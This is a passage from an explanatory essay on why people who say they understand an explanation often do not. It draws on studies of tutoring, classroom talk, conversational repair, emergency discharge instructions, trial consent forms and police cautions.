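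The people who only copied text also lowered their ratings. Meyers and colleagues point out that people are known to give higher answers the first time they fill in a subjective scale than on later occasions. Some of the drop in the standard experiment therefore probably has nothing to do with explaining. Subtracting that part leaves an effect on the explained item of 0.17 points in the second experiment and only 0.06 in the third. Even the larger figure is uncertain, because Meyers and colleagues tested only for a drop in the expected direction and got a p-value of .046, which would miss the 5% threshold in an ordinary two-sided test.

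The spread to other items is better supported, with 0.25 and 0.27 points left after the same subtraction. Each person contributed one rating to the first column and five to the second, so the first is much noisier, and the difference doesn't show that explaining the wrong thing works better than explaining the right one. Dropout could also have skewed the results, because more people finished the copying task than the explanation task (145 against 119 in the third experiment), and those who finished an explanation may be people who readily question themselves. Meyers and colleagues answer that the effect was smaller in the third experiment, even though dropout was greater there.

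Roeder and Nelson had found the same spread in an unpublished 2015 manuscript. After explaining how a national flat tax might work, people claimed to know less about merit pay for teachers, but the study had no control group that explained nothing. An earlier study from Meyers's laboratory also suggests that failing to explain something makes people more modest in general. People who had tried to explain an economic issue gave more weight to a consensus among economists than to the same consensus among the public, and so did people who had tried to explain how a helicopter takes off.

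A thesis from the same university, *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding* (2024), combines the two accounts. In this model, people who fail to explain something notice gaps in their knowledge of it and also temporarily feel less knowledgeable about most other things. The main evidence for the first effect comes from an analysis in which ChatGPT graded the explanations. The further people's explanations fell short of the understanding they had claimed, the more they lowered their ratings, but only for the item they had explained. Some of this correlation may be arithmetic, because a high first rating leaves more room for both a drop and a shortfall. Still, we would expect this pattern if people were learning about the specific item they tried to explain.

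The thesis also shows how easily the effect appears and disappears. Ratings dropped for the plots of familiar films, unlike in Rozenblit and Keil's work. As in that work, they did not drop for common procedures, but when procedures were mixed in with the other items, ratings did not drop for anything. Perhaps people who have just rated their ability to do something ordinary feel competent enough not to lower their other ratings. If so, the ratings depend on what else is on the list as well as on what people know.

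All of this makes the drop in ratings a poor measure of how much ignorance someone has discovered. It casts much less doubt on the ignorance itself, for which the better evidence is what people write and draw when someone asks them to. A misplaced bicycle chain is wrong whatever its owner later thinks of his knowledge of bicycles. (Explaining aloud is for this reason also a way of checking understanding, which a later section takes up.)

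### Thinking harder, and knowing what one ought to know

If people overrate their understanding because they answer too quickly, distracting them should make them overrate it more. Gaviria and Corredor tested this with 262 college students, who rated their understanding of events in their country's history and explained them. While giving their first ratings, some students had to remember patterns of dots and syllables under time pressure, and others had an easier memory task and no time limit. The topics also varied in how socially desirable it was to know about them. Gaviria and Corredor had previously found that people overestimated their understanding more when they felt they ought to know about the topic.

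Neither manipulation had a direct effect on the illusion. When Gaviria and Corredor explored the data further, they found that students under heavier load did worse on the memory tasks, and that those who did worse showed a larger illusion. Students who scored higher on analytical thinking showed a smaller one. These results are suggestive, but the researchers randomised the load, not memory performance. A student who paid little attention throughout the session could have forgotten the dots and rated herself carelessly, without one causing the other. The randomised comparison, which is stronger evidence, showed no sign that distraction makes people overrate themselves.

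The idea that people count other people's knowledge as their own has more support. Zemla and Corral cite studies in which people thought they understood a phenomenon better when they heard that scientists understood it, and when they had access to the internet. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one because they trust its source, and *Overconfidence without Understanding* extends the question to explanations from chatbots. A student whose tutor obviously understands sampling is in much the same position, and may count some of the tutor's understanding as her own.

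### Judging an explanation one has just heard

Most of the research described so far concerns things people thought they already knew. Nobody had just taught Rozenblit and Keil's participants how a zipper works. The statistics student, by contrast, is judging a one-minute explanation she has just heard. Research on reading suggests that people don't judge their understanding much better when the material is short and fresh in their minds.

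In *The Illusion of Knowing* (1982), Arthur Glenberg, Alex Wilkinson and William Epstein gave people texts containing sentences that contradicted each other, and asked them to look for contradictions and rate how well they had understood. The researchers counted an illusion of knowing whenever a reader missed the contradiction but still rated her comprehension as high. This happened often, even though the contradictory sentences were next to each other.

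A reader who understands a text may still miss a contradiction in it by taking one of the conflicting sentences as a slip and carrying on with a sensible version. That explanation is less likely here because the readers knew they were supposed to look for contradictions. They seem to have understood each sentence as it came and taken this as a sign that they had understood the passage. Similarly, a student can follow every sentence of a proof without seeing why the conclusion follows.

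Most later researchers have used ordinary texts. Typically, people read several, rate how well they understood each one, and take a test on each. Metacomprehension accuracy is how closely each reader's ratings match their scores. Unlike the yes rates in the Memphis tutoring study, it shows whether a person who feels she understood one text better than another really did.

The correlations are positive but low. Reviews from before 2010 commonly reported an average of .27. Anja Prinz, Stefanie Golke and Jörg Wittwer (2020) found an average of .24 in *How Accurately Can Learners Discriminate Their Comprehension of Texts?* Chunliang Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Gap Between Comprehension and Metacomprehension*, found an average just under .2 for readers who had no special help.

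Many of these studies use a correlation called gamma, which has a simple interpretation. Take every pair of texts on which a reader gave different ratings and got different scores. Let C be the number of pairs in which the text she rated higher was also the one she did better on, and D the number in which it was the other way round. Then

$$G = \frac{C - D}{C + D}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{C}{C + D} = \frac{1 + G}{2}$$

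With a gamma of .24, the reader picks the better-understood text in 62% of pairs. She would get 50% by tossing a coin.

The true relationship is probably somewhat stronger, because short tests and single ratings both measure comprehension imprecisely, which makes the correlation look weaker than it is. For an ordinary correlation, one can correct for this by dividing by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If the reliabilities were .5 for the tests and .7 for the ratings (figures invented for illustration), an observed correlation of .24 would correspond to about .41. Even at .41, a reader would still often misjudge which parts of a lesson she had understood.

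These figures measure only how accurately people rank texts. A reader can overestimate every test score by 30 points and still rank the texts correctly, or be right on average and rank them at random. A tutor who asks about a single idea can be misled by both kinds of error. She also gets less information than the researchers, who collect a rating on a scale rather than a "yeah".

### What people go by

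Researchers mostly explain these results by saying that people cannot observe their own understanding directly, so they infer it from cues. The best-known cue is fluency, the feeling that something is easy to process. Fluency is a reasonable cue to use, since Gaviria and Corredor note that people typically spend longer on material they find hard to process, expect to remember less of it, and do remember less. It misleads when something such as a pleasant voice, a tidy diagram or familiar words makes an explanation easier to take in without making it easier to understand.

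Familiarity can mislead in a similar way. Zemla and Corral describe an experiment by Nickerson and Adams, who showed Americans the real penny design among fourteen false ones. Fewer than half picked the real one, though they had all handled pennies for years. Our student has heard "sample" and "average" many times, so an explanation that uses these words will sound like something she knows, even if she doesn't take in the new claim about them.

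People's beliefs about learning, as well as their feelings, can affect how well they think they understand. In one study that Gaviria and Corredor cite, experimenters led people to believe that a word's colour affects how they process it. People's predictions of what they would remember then varied with colour, but colour did not affect what they remembered. A student who believes she learns well from pictures might likewise feel surer that she understands after any explanation that includes one.

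Immediately after reading, people still remember much of the wording, which can feel like understanding. Keith Thiede and Mary Anderson (2003) found in *Summarizing Can Improve Metacomprehension Accuracy* that readers judged their comprehension much more accurately if they summarised the texts after a delay rather than straight away. After a delay, readers have to rely on the meaning they took from the text, which is also what they will need in the test. Tutors usually ask "Do you understand?" at the end of an explanation, when the student's own impression is least useful.

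Additions meant to make an explanation more engaging can make it less effective. Zemla and Corral recount an experiment by Harp and Maslich in which students heard a lecture on how lightning forms. Students whose version included interesting but irrelevant details, such as the number of Americans lightning kills each year, recalled less about the process. Other additions raise people's confidence. Ikeda and colleagues found that people rated their understanding of findings about the brain higher when the findings came with an image of brain activity than with a bar chart of the same information.

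Video offers many such cues at once. Zemla and Corral cite an experiment in which some people watched a video of a pilot landing a plane. A professional pilot called the video "100% useless" for learning to land one, but those who watched it were more confident than others that they could land a plane safely. They seem to have taken the apparent ease of the pilot in the video as evidence of their own ability.

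According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, people who follow an explanation of what happens in a natural phenomenon easily assume they also know why it happens. The researchers compared a scientifically correct video about force with one based on common misconceptions. Learners who watched the misleading video were at least as convinced that they understood the topic as those who watched the correct one. This makes sense if they judged their understanding by how easy the video was to follow, because a misconception that matches everyday experience is easier to follow than the correct account. For example, Newton's view that a moving object needs no force to keep it moving can sound wrong to someone who has pushed a shopping trolley. A student who is puzzled by this view may be closer to understanding it than one who immediately claims to understand.

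## Why do listeners who know they are lost say yes anyway?

Some listeners know they stopped following the explanation of samples halfway through, but they still say "yeah" when the tutor asks "Do you understand?" Some may do so only because they are shy, but research on conversation and politeness suggests that confident students also have reasons to say yes, starting with the form of the question.

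### Why yes is the easy answer

In a lecture published in 1987, Harvey Sacks described a preference for agreement. People tend to word a yes/no question so that it leans towards one answer, and whoever replies tends to give that answer if they can. Replies that agree usually come at once and may be a single word, while replies that disagree tend to come after a pause or a "well", and often after an excuse or some partial agreement. Anita Pomerantz described a similar pattern in 1984 in how people respond to each other's opinions. Someone who loved a film can agree straight away that it was wonderful, while someone who hated it may start by praising the music.

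A student may say yes because agreement is the preferred answer, even when she badly wants another explanation. Ingram, in *Epistemic management in mathematics classroom interactions*, notes that preferred answers come quickly and close the exchange, whereas people who can't give one tend to hesitate and often explain why. She also writes that people generally prefer to keep talk moving, and that silences, interruptions and answers like "I don't know" disrupt it. If the statistics student says yes, the tutor can turn the page, but if she says no, the lesson stops and she has to say what she didn't understand, which she may be unable to do.

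Listeners can also answer "Do you understand?" without showing that they do. Koole (2010) studied maths teachers explaining problems to individual students, and Ingram and Andrews report his finding that this question usually got a claim of understanding and no demonstration. Ingram adds that questions beginning "do you know" came up where a demonstration was the preferred response. A student who answers "Do you know what the next step is?" with a bare "yes" sounds evasive or cheeky, because the teacher plainly wants to hear the step. But a bare "yes" is a complete answer to "Do you understand?", and a paraphrase would sound odd. So a lost student who says "yeah" may have lied, but she has given the kind of answer that fits the question.

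Questioners sometimes notice that agreement isn't coming and change the question. In one of Sacks's examples, someone asks, "They have a good cook there?", hears nothing, and adds, "Nothing special?" The other person can now say "no" and still be agreeing. A tutor who hears a pause after "Do you understand?" could similarly add, "Or was that too quick?" The tutor may learn more from the pause than from the answer, since a late, hedged yes resembles the way people normally say no. Neither Sacks nor Pomerantz tested how well hesitation predicts misunderstanding.

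Pomerantz also found an exception for self-criticism, where the preferred response is to disagree. A tutor who says, "I'm explaining this terribly, does it make sense?" presumably wants to make it easier for the student to say no. But the polite reply to the self-criticism is "no, it's fine", which also claims understanding.

### Face

The sociologist Erving Goffman used the word "face" for the public image that people try to keep up in company, and observed that they usually protect other people's as well as their own. Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson built a theory of politeness on this idea, using examples from English, Tamil and Tzeltal, a Mayan language of Mexico. They called requests, criticisms and other acts that endanger someone's face "face-threatening acts". In the 1987 version of the theory, the weight of such an act is

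$$W = D + P + R$$

where D is the social distance between the two people, P is the power that the person addressed has over the person speaking, and R is how much of an imposition the act is in their culture. The heavier the act, the more people soften it, hint at it or avoid it altogether. Nobody has a unit for these quantities, so the formula is useful only for rough comparisons. It implies, for instance, that a student will find it harder to admit confusion to a professor she has just met than to her sister.

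Person, Kreuz and colleagues (1995), in *Pragmatics and Pedagogy*, applied the theory to tutoring, where distance and power are usually both fairly high because the tutor and student don't know each other and the tutor is clearly in control. They reused recordings from the group's earlier work on questions and answers. Some came from the Memphis research methods course, and the rest were 22 sessions in which high school students tutored seventh-graders in algebra.

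A student who tells her tutor "I don't understand" risks looking slow or inattentive. She also implies that the explanation the tutor just gave was no good. Even a student who doesn't care how clever she looks may therefore say she understands, to be kind.

One of the algebra tutors got past a student's false claim of understanding. The tutor asked whether the student had any problem with a certain kind of word problem, and the student said, "Ah, not really." The tutor asked twice more, and the student said no. Then the tutor read out a problem about two people's earnings that called for an equation, and the student said, "Ah, I can't write the equations." The student admitted this before trying the problem, so the student probably knew all along. The tutor's first question had leaned towards "no", and the student went along with it, so a listener can falsely claim to understand without saying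 "yes". The student admitted the difficulty only when given a problem, and Person and colleagues point out that the tutor had to be somewhat rude to get that admission. In ordinary conversation, people accept what others report about themselves, such as what they had for lunch. Setting a problem for someone who has just said she can do it suggests that you don't believe her.

Ingram's study of maths lessons shows what students risk by being honest in front of a class. She analysed 42 lessons from eight English secondary schools, some of which also featured in her work with Andrews. In more than 14 hours of whole-class talk, students openly said or showed only six times that they didn't understand. In five of these cases, the teacher put the problem off until they could talk to the student alone. When one student said "I don't get how it works", the teacher replied "You will in a minute" and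 promised to come and sit down with them. This is kind, and sensible with thirty people waiting, but it also treats the confusion as that student's own and as something that holds up the lesson.

Saying they had forgotten was less awkward for students. When a student said "I can't remember", the teacher always accepted it and asked someone else. After "I don't know", teachers kept questioning the same student until the answer came, unless they first turned the problem into one of memory by asking who could remember. One student who hesitated between two answers was told they had "a fifty fifty shot". When another switched from "I don't know" to "I can't remember", the teacher moved on.

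Ingram's explanation is that students who say they forgot something take the blame themselves, while students who say they don't know it imply that the teacher failed to teach it. Teachers may also have persisted after "I don't know" simply because a hint often helps. Either way, students who said it faced more questions in front of the class, which would discourage them from saying it again.

### Speakers let misunderstandings pass too

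Politeness also affects what tutors tell students. In one of the Memphis sessions, the tutor asked what an inferential statistic was, and the student said it gives information about what is going to happen. This was wrong, since inferential statistics let people generalise from a sample to a population. The tutor began her reply with "Also", as if adding to a correct answer. An algebra tutor told a student that his way of multiplying out brackets was "one way to do it" when it didn't work.

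A student who hears "also" may reasonably conclude that he was right. If he then says that he understands, he means it. The two kinds of false yes are therefore connected, because a tutor who avoids embarrassing students can turn a doubtful student into a sincerely mistaken one. Person and colleagues chose these excerpts to illustrate the theory and deliberately didn't count anything, so the excerpts show that this happens, but not how often or how much it harms learning.

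Hauser (2017), in *Avoiding initiation of repair in L2 conversations-for-learning*, examined a more extreme case. Over seven months he recorded 19 meetings, totalling about thirteen and a half hours, with a Japanese man he calls Nori, the assistant manager of a Honolulu restaurant. They met so that Nori could practise English. Nori often misunderstood a question, and his answers made this obvious. When Hauser asked how often he played golf, Nori said, "ten years?" Hauser replied, "oh you've played for ten years?", waited for Nori to confirm it, and then asked about frequency as though it were a new question, when he could have said, "No, how often?"

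On another occasion, Hauser asked how Nori's front door had broken. Nori said "yeah" and began talking about a telephone cable that someone had cut in his neighbourhood. The two men discussed phone bills and email for about ten minutes before Hauser asked, "so what happened to your door". In every case of avoided repair that Hauser found, Nori had misunderstood and Hauser, the fluent speaker, let it pass. By doing so, he kept the conversation going and treated Nori as someone able to take part in it.

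That seems a good reason in language practice, where constant correction would leave little conversation to practise. Without correction, though, Nori couldn't tell from Hauser's response that he had misunderstood. Hauser did sometimes initiate repair, and he usually returned to the missed question eventually, so he was often only postponing the repair. The evidence comes from one pair of people, one of whom was the researcher. But if a fluent speaker with no exam to pass and no reputation at stake leaves obvious misunderstandings uncorrected, it is hardly surprising that a student keeps quiet about one that only she can see.

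### Yet people ask for repair all the time

People often speak up in informal conversation, which suggests that doing so isn't always this awkward. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, found 2,053 cases of other-initiated repair in 48.5 hours of informal conversation across 12 languages, about one every 1.4 minutes. The languages included Dutch, Mandarin, Argentine Sign Language and Yélî Dnye, which is spoken on an island in Melanesia, and the average gap between cases was under five minutes in every language. Kendrick (2015), in *Other-initiated repair in English*, found 227 cases in 411 minutes of informal talk in Britain and the United States, about one every 1.8 minutes.

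Friends can be persistent in asking what someone means. In one of Kendrick's recordings, a man asks his housemates when they will be ready and, when one of them asks what for, says "To do the boost." The two of them ask him five times in all what he is talking about, and the fifth time one says, "I don't understand." He then explains that he means "Leave." He was being obscure on purpose, so nobody had to feel stupid for not following him.

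These figures rule out a general reluctance to admit trouble, but they don't show what share of the trouble people admit to, because nobody can count the times a listener was puzzled and said nothing. A listener who speaks up every minute and a half might be reporting nearly all of her problems or only a few. The conversations were also between family and friends, who have little social distance or difference in power between them.

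The repairs also took little time or effort. Dingemanse and colleagues sorted listeners' requests into three types: signaling trouble without saying where it is ("Huh?"), asking about one part of what they heard ("Who?"), and offering a guess for confirmation ("She had a boy?"). On average, the request and the solution together took no longer than the original remark. Listeners in all 12 languages tended to choose the most specific type they could, which saves the speaker work.

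A student who has lost the thread of an explanation can't easily use any of these. She can't ask "Who?", because no single word is the problem, and she can't offer a guess if she has none. "What?" won't work either, because it refers to the last thing the speaker said, as Kendrick explains. If the tutor has talked for a minute and finished with "Do you understand?", a student who says "What?" will probably hear that question again. Dingemanse and colleagues estimated that listeners ordinarily use this type for 39% of their repair requests, but for only 16% when other talk has come between the problem and the request. The student can still say "I don't understand", but she loses the most face that way and gives the tutor the least idea of where to start.

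The preference for letting speakers correct themselves makes this worse. Emanuel Schegloff, Gail Jefferson and Harvey Sacks argued in 1977 that people organise conversation so that speakers usually get to fix their own mistakes. Listeners tend to wait a moment for the speaker to do so, and when they step in, they usually point out the problem and let the speaker correct it. This works well for a wrong name, which the speaker may notice within a second. But during an explanation, a polite listener who waits for the tutor to clear something up falls further behind with every sentence, and the point where she got lost becomes harder to find.

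### When is it worth speaking up?

According to *We're running out of fuel*, a paper that takes its title from a pilot's radio message, three factors decide whether people repair a misunderstanding. They are how aware people are of the misunderstanding, what they stand to lose if it continues, and the time, effort and loss of face involved in repairing it.

The paper presents these as curves on a chart. A simple inequality gives curves of much the same shape. Let p be how likely a listener thinks it is that she has misunderstood, M what it would cost her to leave things as they are, and R what it would cost her to raise the problem. She should speak up if

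$$pM > R$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the student is 90% sure she is lost (p = 0.9), but the topic matters little to her (M = 2) and admitting it would be embarrassing (R = 3). Then pM is 1.8, which is below R, and she says "yeah". If the topic is on tomorrow's exam (M = 10), pM is 9 and she asks. If she only faintly suspects that she missed something (p = 0.2), pM is 2 even with the exam tomorrow, and she says "yeah" again. The tutor therefore hears the same word from a student who is nearly sure she is lost and from one who barely suspects it.

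One example in the paper comes from Herbert Clark, a psychologist who did much of the work on grounding. Clark ordered tea in a café and specified English breakfast. The server asked, "That was Earl Grey?" and Clark said, "Right." He knew the server had the wrong tea and could have corrected the mistake in two words. He later wrote that people may accept such a mistake as "too trivial, disrupting, or embarrassing to correct".

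*We're running out of fuel* lists six drawbacks of correcting the server. Two are practical: it takes extra time and extra effort. The other four concern face. Clark might seem to admit that he had ordered unclearly, he would draw attention to the server's failure to catch the order, he would be rejecting what the server had just proposed, and he might look rude and have to apologise. All six have counterparts in the statistics lesson, where the student has more to lose than Clark did.

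The server's question was also good by the standards of grounding. Its content revealed the mistake, but Clark still gave a false yes because the question needed only confirmation. Similarly, a tutor who asks, "So you see that small samples vary more?" shows what she wants the student to understand but learns little more than she would from asking, "Do you understand?" An answer is informative only if the listener has to supply the content.

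### "Okay"

On 25 January 1990, Avianca Flight 52 ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island after circling for more than an hour near New York's JFK airport. After a failed attempt to land, the captain told the first officer to tell the controllers that the plane was in an emergency. The first officer confirmed their heading and added, "we'll try once again. We're running out of fuel," and the controller answered, "Okay."

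With that "okay," the controller claimed to understand a message that he had only half understood. Pilots who need help are supposed to say "pan pan" for an urgent problem and "mayday" for an immediate threat to life. The first officer said neither, and the controller inferred that the plane was low on fuel but not desperate. Both men wanted the plane to land safely, and a misunderstanding could be fatal, so the paper attributes the failure to ignorance. The controller didn't know that he had misunderstood, and the first officer didn't know that his wording was the reason.

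The transcript gives some support to this reading. Shortly before the crash, a controller asked whether the plane had enough fuel to reach the airport, but by then nobody answered. Asking took one sentence and apparently caused no awkwardness, so embarrassment is unlikely to have stopped the controllers from asking earlier. The first officer is harder to classify. He told the controller that they had "lost two engines" and added, "we need priority, please", which is very polite for someone in that position. The recording is consistent with his believing that he had made himself clear, like the speakers in Keysar and Henly's experiment, and also with his finding it hard to be blunt.

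A second false assurance passed between the two pilots. When the captain asked what the controller had said, the first officer gave the heading and altitude and said he had told the controller they would attempt another landing. The captain responded, "Advise him we are emergency!", presumably because the first officer hadn't mentioned an emergency. The captain then asked, "Did you tell him?" and the first officer replied, "Yes sir. I already advised him." This reply gave the captain no details to check, whereas the earlier one had included enough for him to notice what was missing.

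People may also stay silent to protect someone else's face. According to an analysis by Barry Strauch that the paper cites, junior crew members on JAL Cargo Flight 8054, which crashed, did not question or correct the captain's wrong control inputs because correcting a superior would have been too great a threat to his face. If so, concern for his face outweighed even the risk of death, though the crew may have been less sure of the danger than they seem in hindsight.

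This uncertainty points to a weakness in the account, which can explain any silence afterwards by saying that people were unaware of the problem or that speaking up must have had drawbacks. Testing the account requires measuring or varying those drawbacks in advance. *We're running out of fuel* acknowledges that it has no such data, but it proposes suitable experiments, in which people would work on a task together while researchers varied, for example, the background noise. For now, its three factors are a sensible list of what to look for.

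### When a false yes is reasonable

The same account implies that many false yeses do no harm. Clark, for example, drank Earl Grey. In another of the paper's examples, one of a group of people building with LEGO says, in Danish, that he is "thinking something with some bridges". Two others say "yeah", and one reaches for the bricks. None of them can have known exactly what he meant, and perhaps he didn't either. They could work it out faster by building than by asking.

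A student who says yes may be making a similar bet. If the tutor is about to work through an example, the student can reasonably expect it to clear up her confusion, so interrupting now would spend time on a problem that may solve itself. Her "yeah" then means something like "carry on". The bet fails when the tutor takes it to mean that she doesn't need the example.

Sometimes a listener says yes because she knows something is wrong but can't tell what. The paper describes a customer who wanted to buy a television and rang a repair centre by mistake. The operator, thinking he had a set that needed mending, asked, "Seventeen inch?", and the customer said, "Okay." Several confused turns later, the customer said he wanted to buy a television. The operator asked whether he meant the centre should buy one, and the customer said, "Uh huh." Both had noticed the conversation was going badly, and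 both asked or answered whatever seemed to come next. A student who is this confused can't truthfully say yes, but she also doesn't have a useful question to ask.

### Where people keep quiet most

Listeners may well admit the smallest share of their confusion in whole-class teaching, though this is partly a guess because no study has measured that share in different settings. Students in Ingram's lessons said they didn't understand about once every two hours and twenty minutes, while the friends and relatives in Dingemanse and colleagues' recordings asked for repair about a hundred times as often. The comparison exaggerates the difference in one way, because Ingram searched for remarks such as "I don't get it" and would have missed a simple "huh?" It also understates the difference, because each class contained many more people who might have been lost.

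Students most often start an exchange in class with a question or a request for repair, as Kääntä and Kasper (2018) note in reviewing earlier research. Ingram cites work by Jakonen in which secondary students who didn't know something were more likely to ask a classmate than the teacher. They evidently wanted to know, and presumably chose classmates because it was less embarrassing to admit ignorance to them.

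The subject being taught may also matter. Person and colleagues had the impression that the research methods tutors relied on politeness more than the algebra tutors did. They suggest this is because algebra has clear answers. A tutor can easily say that five is wrong, but a student who says a study design is "less powerful" may be right, half right or repeating a phrase. But the algebra tutors were also younger, and Person and colleagues couldn't rule out age as the explanation.

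These studies suggest that listeners are most likely to hide confusion when the explainer has power over them, other people are watching, time is short, and the explanation was long enough that they can't say where they lost it. Private tutoring removes the audience but few of the other conditions, and the Memphis students still answered yes about nine times in ten. Person and colleagues recommend telling students at the start that the tutor will test them and will say when an answer is wrong, so that neither comes across as an insult. That should make it easier for students who know they are lost to admit it, but they still have to tell the person who gave the explanation that it didn't work.

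## How often do patients and suspects who say they understand turn out not to?

If the statistics student says she understands when she is lost, her tutor can still find out next week. But a patient who says he understands a nurse's discharge instructions then goes home, and a suspect who says he understands a police caution must decide at once whether to answer questions. Researchers have tested patients and suspects on the instructions or warnings they said they understood, a check the Memphis tutoring study did not include.

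### Patients leaving the emergency department

In one study, researchers interviewed 140 adults, either patients or their main carers, after emergency visits in two health systems. The interviewees rated how well they understood the diagnosis and its cause, the care they had received, what to do next, and when to come back. Two researchers then compared what each person recalled with the medical records. Recall was incomplete in at least one of these four areas for 78% of people, and in two or more for 51%. People had noticed difficulty in only 20% of the cases where their recall fell short, so a nurse who asked whether anything was unclear would have missed about four in five of these gaps.

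Care after the visit accounted for 34% of the gaps, and the diagnosis and its cause for only 15%. So patients were more likely to misunderstand what they had to do than what was wrong with them, and at home nobody would be there to correct them.

The 78% includes people who left out something small, because anything short of complete agreement with the records counted as a gap. Records also show what staff wrote down, which may differ from what they told the patient. In *Patients' comprehension of their emergency department encounter*, Musso, Perret and Sanders dealt with this problem by having physicians observe the visits. The observers found that doctors often left out test results and diagnoses, so some patients never received that information. But 65.9% of patients showed less than "good" understanding in at least one area, and many failed to understand things their doctor had told them.

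For *Examining patient comprehension of emergency department discharge instructions* (2015), researchers asked 75 patients how well they understood their instructions and then questioned them about the details. The patients' ratings correlated only weakly with physicians' ratings of their answers (.22, p = .08). The correlation was about .33 for women and .34 for patients with less than four years of college, but close to zero for men and for the most educated patients. Splitting 75 patients into two leaves groups so small that these differences could easily have arisen by chance, so they don't establish that educated men are the worst judges of what they know.

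Patients don't always claim to understand. In the hospital described in *Patients Understanding of their Diagnosis and Treatment Plans During Discharge*, staff gave out written material in English, although only 30% of patients could read English sentences. About half said they understood their condition. Only 7% could name their drugs, though a patient might understand her condition without remembering the names. Perhaps more people admit confusion when the obstacle is as obvious as a foreign language.

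*Gender differences in the comprehension of care plans* cites a review of 21 studies of discharge instructions, which noted that clinicians rarely check what patients have understood.

### Patients who agree to join a trial

Medical researchers need informed consent from the people they experiment on, so they have a legal and ethical reason to measure understanding. Many use the Quality of Informed Consent questionnaire. Patients agree or disagree with 20 statements about the trial, or tick "unsure", and then rate how well they understood 14 aspects of it.

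In *Satisfaction with the decision to participate in cancer clinical trials is high*, 102 patients averaged 91.5 out of 100 for how well they felt they understood, and 77.6 for what they knew. The two scales measure different things, so the gap doesn't mean that patients overestimated themselves by 14 points. The correlation between the two scores is more informative, and it was statistically significant but low.

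Brandberg, Akre and Bergenmar, in *Knowledge and understanding of information after taking decision to participate or not*, sent the questionnaire to 100 Swedish men whose doctors had invited them to join a trial comparing surgery with radiotherapy for prostate cancer. Eighty replied. More than 80% knew that they could refuse and that the trial allocated treatments at random. Fewer than 40% knew that neither treatment had proved to be the best, and only 12% answered correctly about the trial's additional risks. (An "unsure" counted as wrong, so some of these men knew that they didn't know.)

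The men who joined the trial reported a better understanding of its experimental nature than the men who declined, but were less likely to know that neither treatment had proved superior. Brandberg and colleagues suggest that feeling well informed may have helped some men decide to join, or that joining may have made them overrate their understanding. If either is right, asking only those who consent will overstate how well people in general feel they understand.

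German pupils did much better on a sample consent form. According to *Consent to research participation*, 87% of about 280 pupils called the form easy or very easy to understand, and between 80% and 95% correctly answered each of four questions about it. But on a fifth question, only 33% chose the intended answer, that participants gain no personal benefit, while 58% thought the study medicine would help them get better.

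Doctors normally prescribe a medicine because they expect it to help the person taking it. Trial participants who fail to separate research from treatment have what researchers call the "therapeutic misconception". They can read the whole consent form and, like viewers of the misleading physics video, not feel lost. Participants seem to have other gaps in understanding that they don't notice. *The reality of informed consent*, a systematic review, found that more than half of participants understood that taking part was voluntary and that they could withdraw. They had much more trouble with risks, side effects and the use of placebos, and only a small minority understood everything they had consented to.

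*Struggling with extensive informed consent procedures for cancer trials* describes surveys at a cancer centre in which most patients reported a high level of comprehension, but 20% could not correctly name their own cancer. That share was the same among patients in trials, who go through a longer consent procedure, as among patients in routine care.

### Suspects and the police caution

Police in England and Wales read suspects a 37-word caution. It tells them that they do not have to say anything, that their defence may suffer if they keep back something they later rely on in court, and that anything they say may become evidence. In *Understanding of the current police caution (England and Wales) among suspects*, Fenner, Gudjonsson and Clare (2002) presented the caution the way police would, to 30 suspects in a police station and 24 people at a nearby job centre. Of the 54, 52 said they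 understood it fully, but none of them could explain it completely when asked.

Researchers elsewhere have found much the same. Cooke and Philip (1998) tested young offenders in *Comprehending the Scottish caution*, and Kidd and Sullivan (2014) tested university students in *Awareness and comprehension of the right to silence in Queensland, Australia*. Rendall, MacMahon and Kidd tested people with intellectual disabilities. *Cautionary tale*, a thesis on the same experiment, reports that all the participants claimed to understand.

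| Study | Who heard the caution | Said they understood | Showed that they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenner and colleagues | 54 suspects and job centre visitors | 96% | None explained it fully |
| Cooke and Philip | 100 convicted young offenders | 89% | 11% understood it fully |
| Kidd and Sullivan | 140 students | 99% | Restated 26% of its content on average |
| Rendall and colleagues | 30 people with intellectual disabilities | 100% | None understood it adequately |

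Each study asked people whether they understood a short passage and tested them on that same passage, and the gap between claimed and tested understanding was very large. But so few people said no that we can't tell whether they understood less than those who said yes. Kidd and Sullivan had planned to make this comparison but had to drop it, because only one of their 140 students said they did not understand.

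These tests were also strict. Kidd and Sullivan report that in *Understanding of the current police caution (England and Wales)* (Clare, Gudjonsson and Harari, 1998), only 48% of the police officers tested could explain all three sentences after hearing the whole caution. Many officers probably don't fully understand a warning that is part of their job, and some people who do understand it probably can't explain it completely on request.

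The Queensland scoring was even stricter. Kidd and Sullivan divided the caution into 34 pieces, including "or speak" and "Do you understand?", which a sensible paraphrase would leave out. Before hearing the caution, 70% of the students wrote that suspects have the right to remain silent. Only 46% wrote it afterwards, though they are unlikely to have forgotten it in between. In a separate quiz, 91% knew that they didn't have to answer police questions. The 26% in the table is therefore a poor measure of how much they understood.

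But in the same quiz, 46% of the students were wrong about whether refusing to answer questions would count against them in court. The Queensland caution doesn't mention this, so a student could understand every word of it and still not know the answer.

### Hearing it once

Part of the problem is memory. Eastwood and Snook (*Comprehending Canadian police cautions*, 2009) read two cautions aloud to 56 people, then showed them the text one sentence at a time. After listening, 4% fully understood the caution about silence and 7% the one about lawyers. After reading, the figures rose to 48% and 32%. The written version always came second, so practice may have helped, but explaining a sentence is also much easier while looking at it.

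Another experiment avoided the practice problem by randomly assigning 60 people to hear a Scottish caution, read it, or do both. Only 5% of those who just heard it understood it fully, compared with 40% of those who just read it. Yet all but three of the 60 people (95%) claimed to understand it fully, so at least 17 of the 20 in each group must have made the claim. An officer who relied on asking "Do you understand?" could therefore have missed the advantage of giving people a printed card over reading the caution aloud.

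People who fail after listening but succeed after reading may understand the caution and merely forget it. But a suspect needs to remember his rights during questioning, and Kidd and Sullivan note that police in most of Australia only have to say the caution aloud.

Even people who do well on the test may not have learned much from the explanation. *Measuring Police Caution Comprehension in Adult Offenders* (Chaulk, 2013) reports that 60 Canadian offenders scored 30% on average after hearing two cautions, while another 16 who heard no caution scored 15%. The second group was small and was added afterwards, but the comparison suggests that about half of what the listeners knew came from elsewhere. Similarly, a student who already knew about small samples can truthfully tell her tutor that she understands, but her answer doesn't show whether the explanation worked.

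### "Everyone knows" the Miranda warning

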